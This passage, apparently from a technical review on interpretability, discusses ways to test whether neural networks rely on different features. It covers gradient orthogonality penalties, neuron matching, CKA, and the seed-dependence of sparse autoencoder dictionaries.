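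With this addition, four networks were enough to find one that did well on each block. Training each network further on only the pixels most relevant to it raised the average for eight networks to 84.8%, close to the upper limit. The same idea can improve comparisons of finished maps. Projecting the two beak maps onto the realistic direction before comparing them changes their cosine similarity from 0 to 1, the correct value.

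It is hard to know which directions are realistic. Teney and colleagues learned them from unlabelled images that included the test images, so the method had access to examples in which the four blocks no longer all indicated the same class. The four-block images are also much easier to model than photographs of the world, since they vary in only about 24 independent ways by the researchers' estimate.

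Another test of the method used microscope images of tissue, where the task was to detect tumours in images from hospitals not used in training. Without penalties, the best of 12 classifiers had an accuracy of 68.4%. The best accuracy rose to 74.6% with the cosine penalty and to 81.6% after restricting the gradients to realistic directions. This is good evidence that the classifiers behaved differently from one another, but as in the ResNet experiments, the gradients were taken with respect to the features of a pretrained network, not pixels.

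One comparison in this follow-up still relies on maps. Three models gave the same answers to most questions about photographs, and Teney and colleagues cite different Grad-CAM maps as evidence that the models used different visual clues. Editing the regions the maps highlight would be a stronger test.

### Different features without orthogonal gradients

*Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) shows that two classifiers that depend on independent causes of variation need not have orthogonal input gradients, because the causes may be mixed together in the pixels. Non-orthogonal gradients therefore don't establish that two networks rely on the same features.

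For example, suppose a bird's paleness, $z_1$, and the brightness of the light, $z_2$, are independent. A pixel on the bird records $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$, and a pixel on the background records $x_2 = z_2$. A network that uses only the bird's paleness has to compute $x_1 - x_2$, while one that uses only the light computes $x_2$. Their gradients are $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a cosine of −0.71. The squared cosine is 0.5, so the penalty would push the networks away from this solution even though they have no feature in common. If the gradients' signs are dropped, the cosine is 0.71, and the networks' maps would look similar.

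Changing the bird's paleness without changing the light affects only the first network, so this edit shows that the two networks rely on different features. Projecting onto realistic directions doesn't show the difference, because both pixels can vary freely.

### Matching neurons and comparing layers

Another approach is to compare the networks' internal activations. The study of convergent learning described at the beginning matched neurons in three ways, based on their responses to the same images. One method paired each neuron with a single counterpart, another predicted each neuron's activation from a small set of neurons in the other network, and the third grouped neurons from both networks into clusters.

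Pairing single neurons can fail to show that two networks represent the same information. Suppose network A has one neuron for stripes, $s$, and one for spots, $t$, while network B has neurons that compute $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s - t)/\sqrt{2}$. If $s$ and $t$ are uncorrelated and vary equally, no neuron in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in B, although each network's activations can be computed exactly from the other's.

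Measures that compare whole layers avoid this problem. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of images, and then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{p,q} K_{pq} L_{pq}}{\sqrt{\sum_{p,q} K_{pq}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{p,q} L_{pq}^2}}$$

Here $K_{pq}$ is the dot product of the first network's activations for images $p$ and $q$, after subtracting each neuron's mean, and $L_{pq}$ is the same quantity for the second network. In the example of stripes and spots, the two tables are identical, so CKA is 1.

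Moving from pixels to internal activations doesn't avoid the problem of choosing images, because CKA still depends on the probe images. For the two bird networks, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and $x_1$, the CKA of the outputs is exactly 1 on images in which the head is brighter, but 0.25 on the images $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$.

A low CKA doesn't prove that two networks work differently either. Yunis trained image classifiers one after another, penalizing CKA between their middle layers. A linear classifier on the networks' combined activations reached 35.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 29.8% for networks retrained without the penalty, so the penalty seems to have produced more varied features. In language models, the same penalty lowered CKA but did not improve performance on new text. The gradients of the task loss at the same layers remained as similar as before. Yunis interprets this as a sign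 that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions. This result resembles the orthogonal gradients within a single digit.

### Dictionaries of features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers now decompose activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. If such a dictionary listed a network's true features, researchers could compare two networks by comparing their dictionaries.

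Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the dictionary is unique. They trained SAEs on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed. The type of SAE they mainly used computes

$$\hat{x} = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(Ex + e) + d$$

where $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. The encoder $E$ scores every dictionary entry, TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores, and the decoder $D$ turns them back into an activation vector. The vectors $e$ and $d$ are biases.

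An algorithm then paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize their total similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. In the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries per dictionary, the two dictionaries shared 30% of their features. In the smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 entries per dictionary, they shared 42%. When nine dictionaries for Pythia were compared, about 35% of the entries in a given dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

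The overlap depends on the SAE's design. Earlier studies of a different type of SAE, with fewer entries, had found that more than 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this type is more stable, and that overlap rises with longer training and falls as the dictionary grows. The matching rule is also strict, because an entry that corresponds to two narrower ones in the other dictionary can be paired with only one of them. Many of the unmatched entries had a clear meaning, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a complete and universal list of features.

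Both dictionaries in this experiment described the same network, so if dictionaries for two different networks shared 30% of their features, the other 70% might come from the SAEs' random seeds rather than from differences between the networks. A fair comparison would require training several SAEs on each network and measuring the overlap within each network first. Paulo and Belrose studied language models, and the overlap for image classifiers could be higher or lower. Untrained networks are a useful second control, as they are for saliency maps.

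A network may also contain a feature that has no influence on its output. Yunis trained a linear classifier to distinguish cars from trucks using the middle layers of the early networks, whose outputs followed the digit. It was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the late networks that used the photograph. Yunis cautions that these figures are probably high, because the linear classifier was nearly as large as the networks. Still, finding the same features in both sets of networks would not show that only the late ones used this information. Testing that requires suppressing the feature inside each network and measuring how much the output changes.
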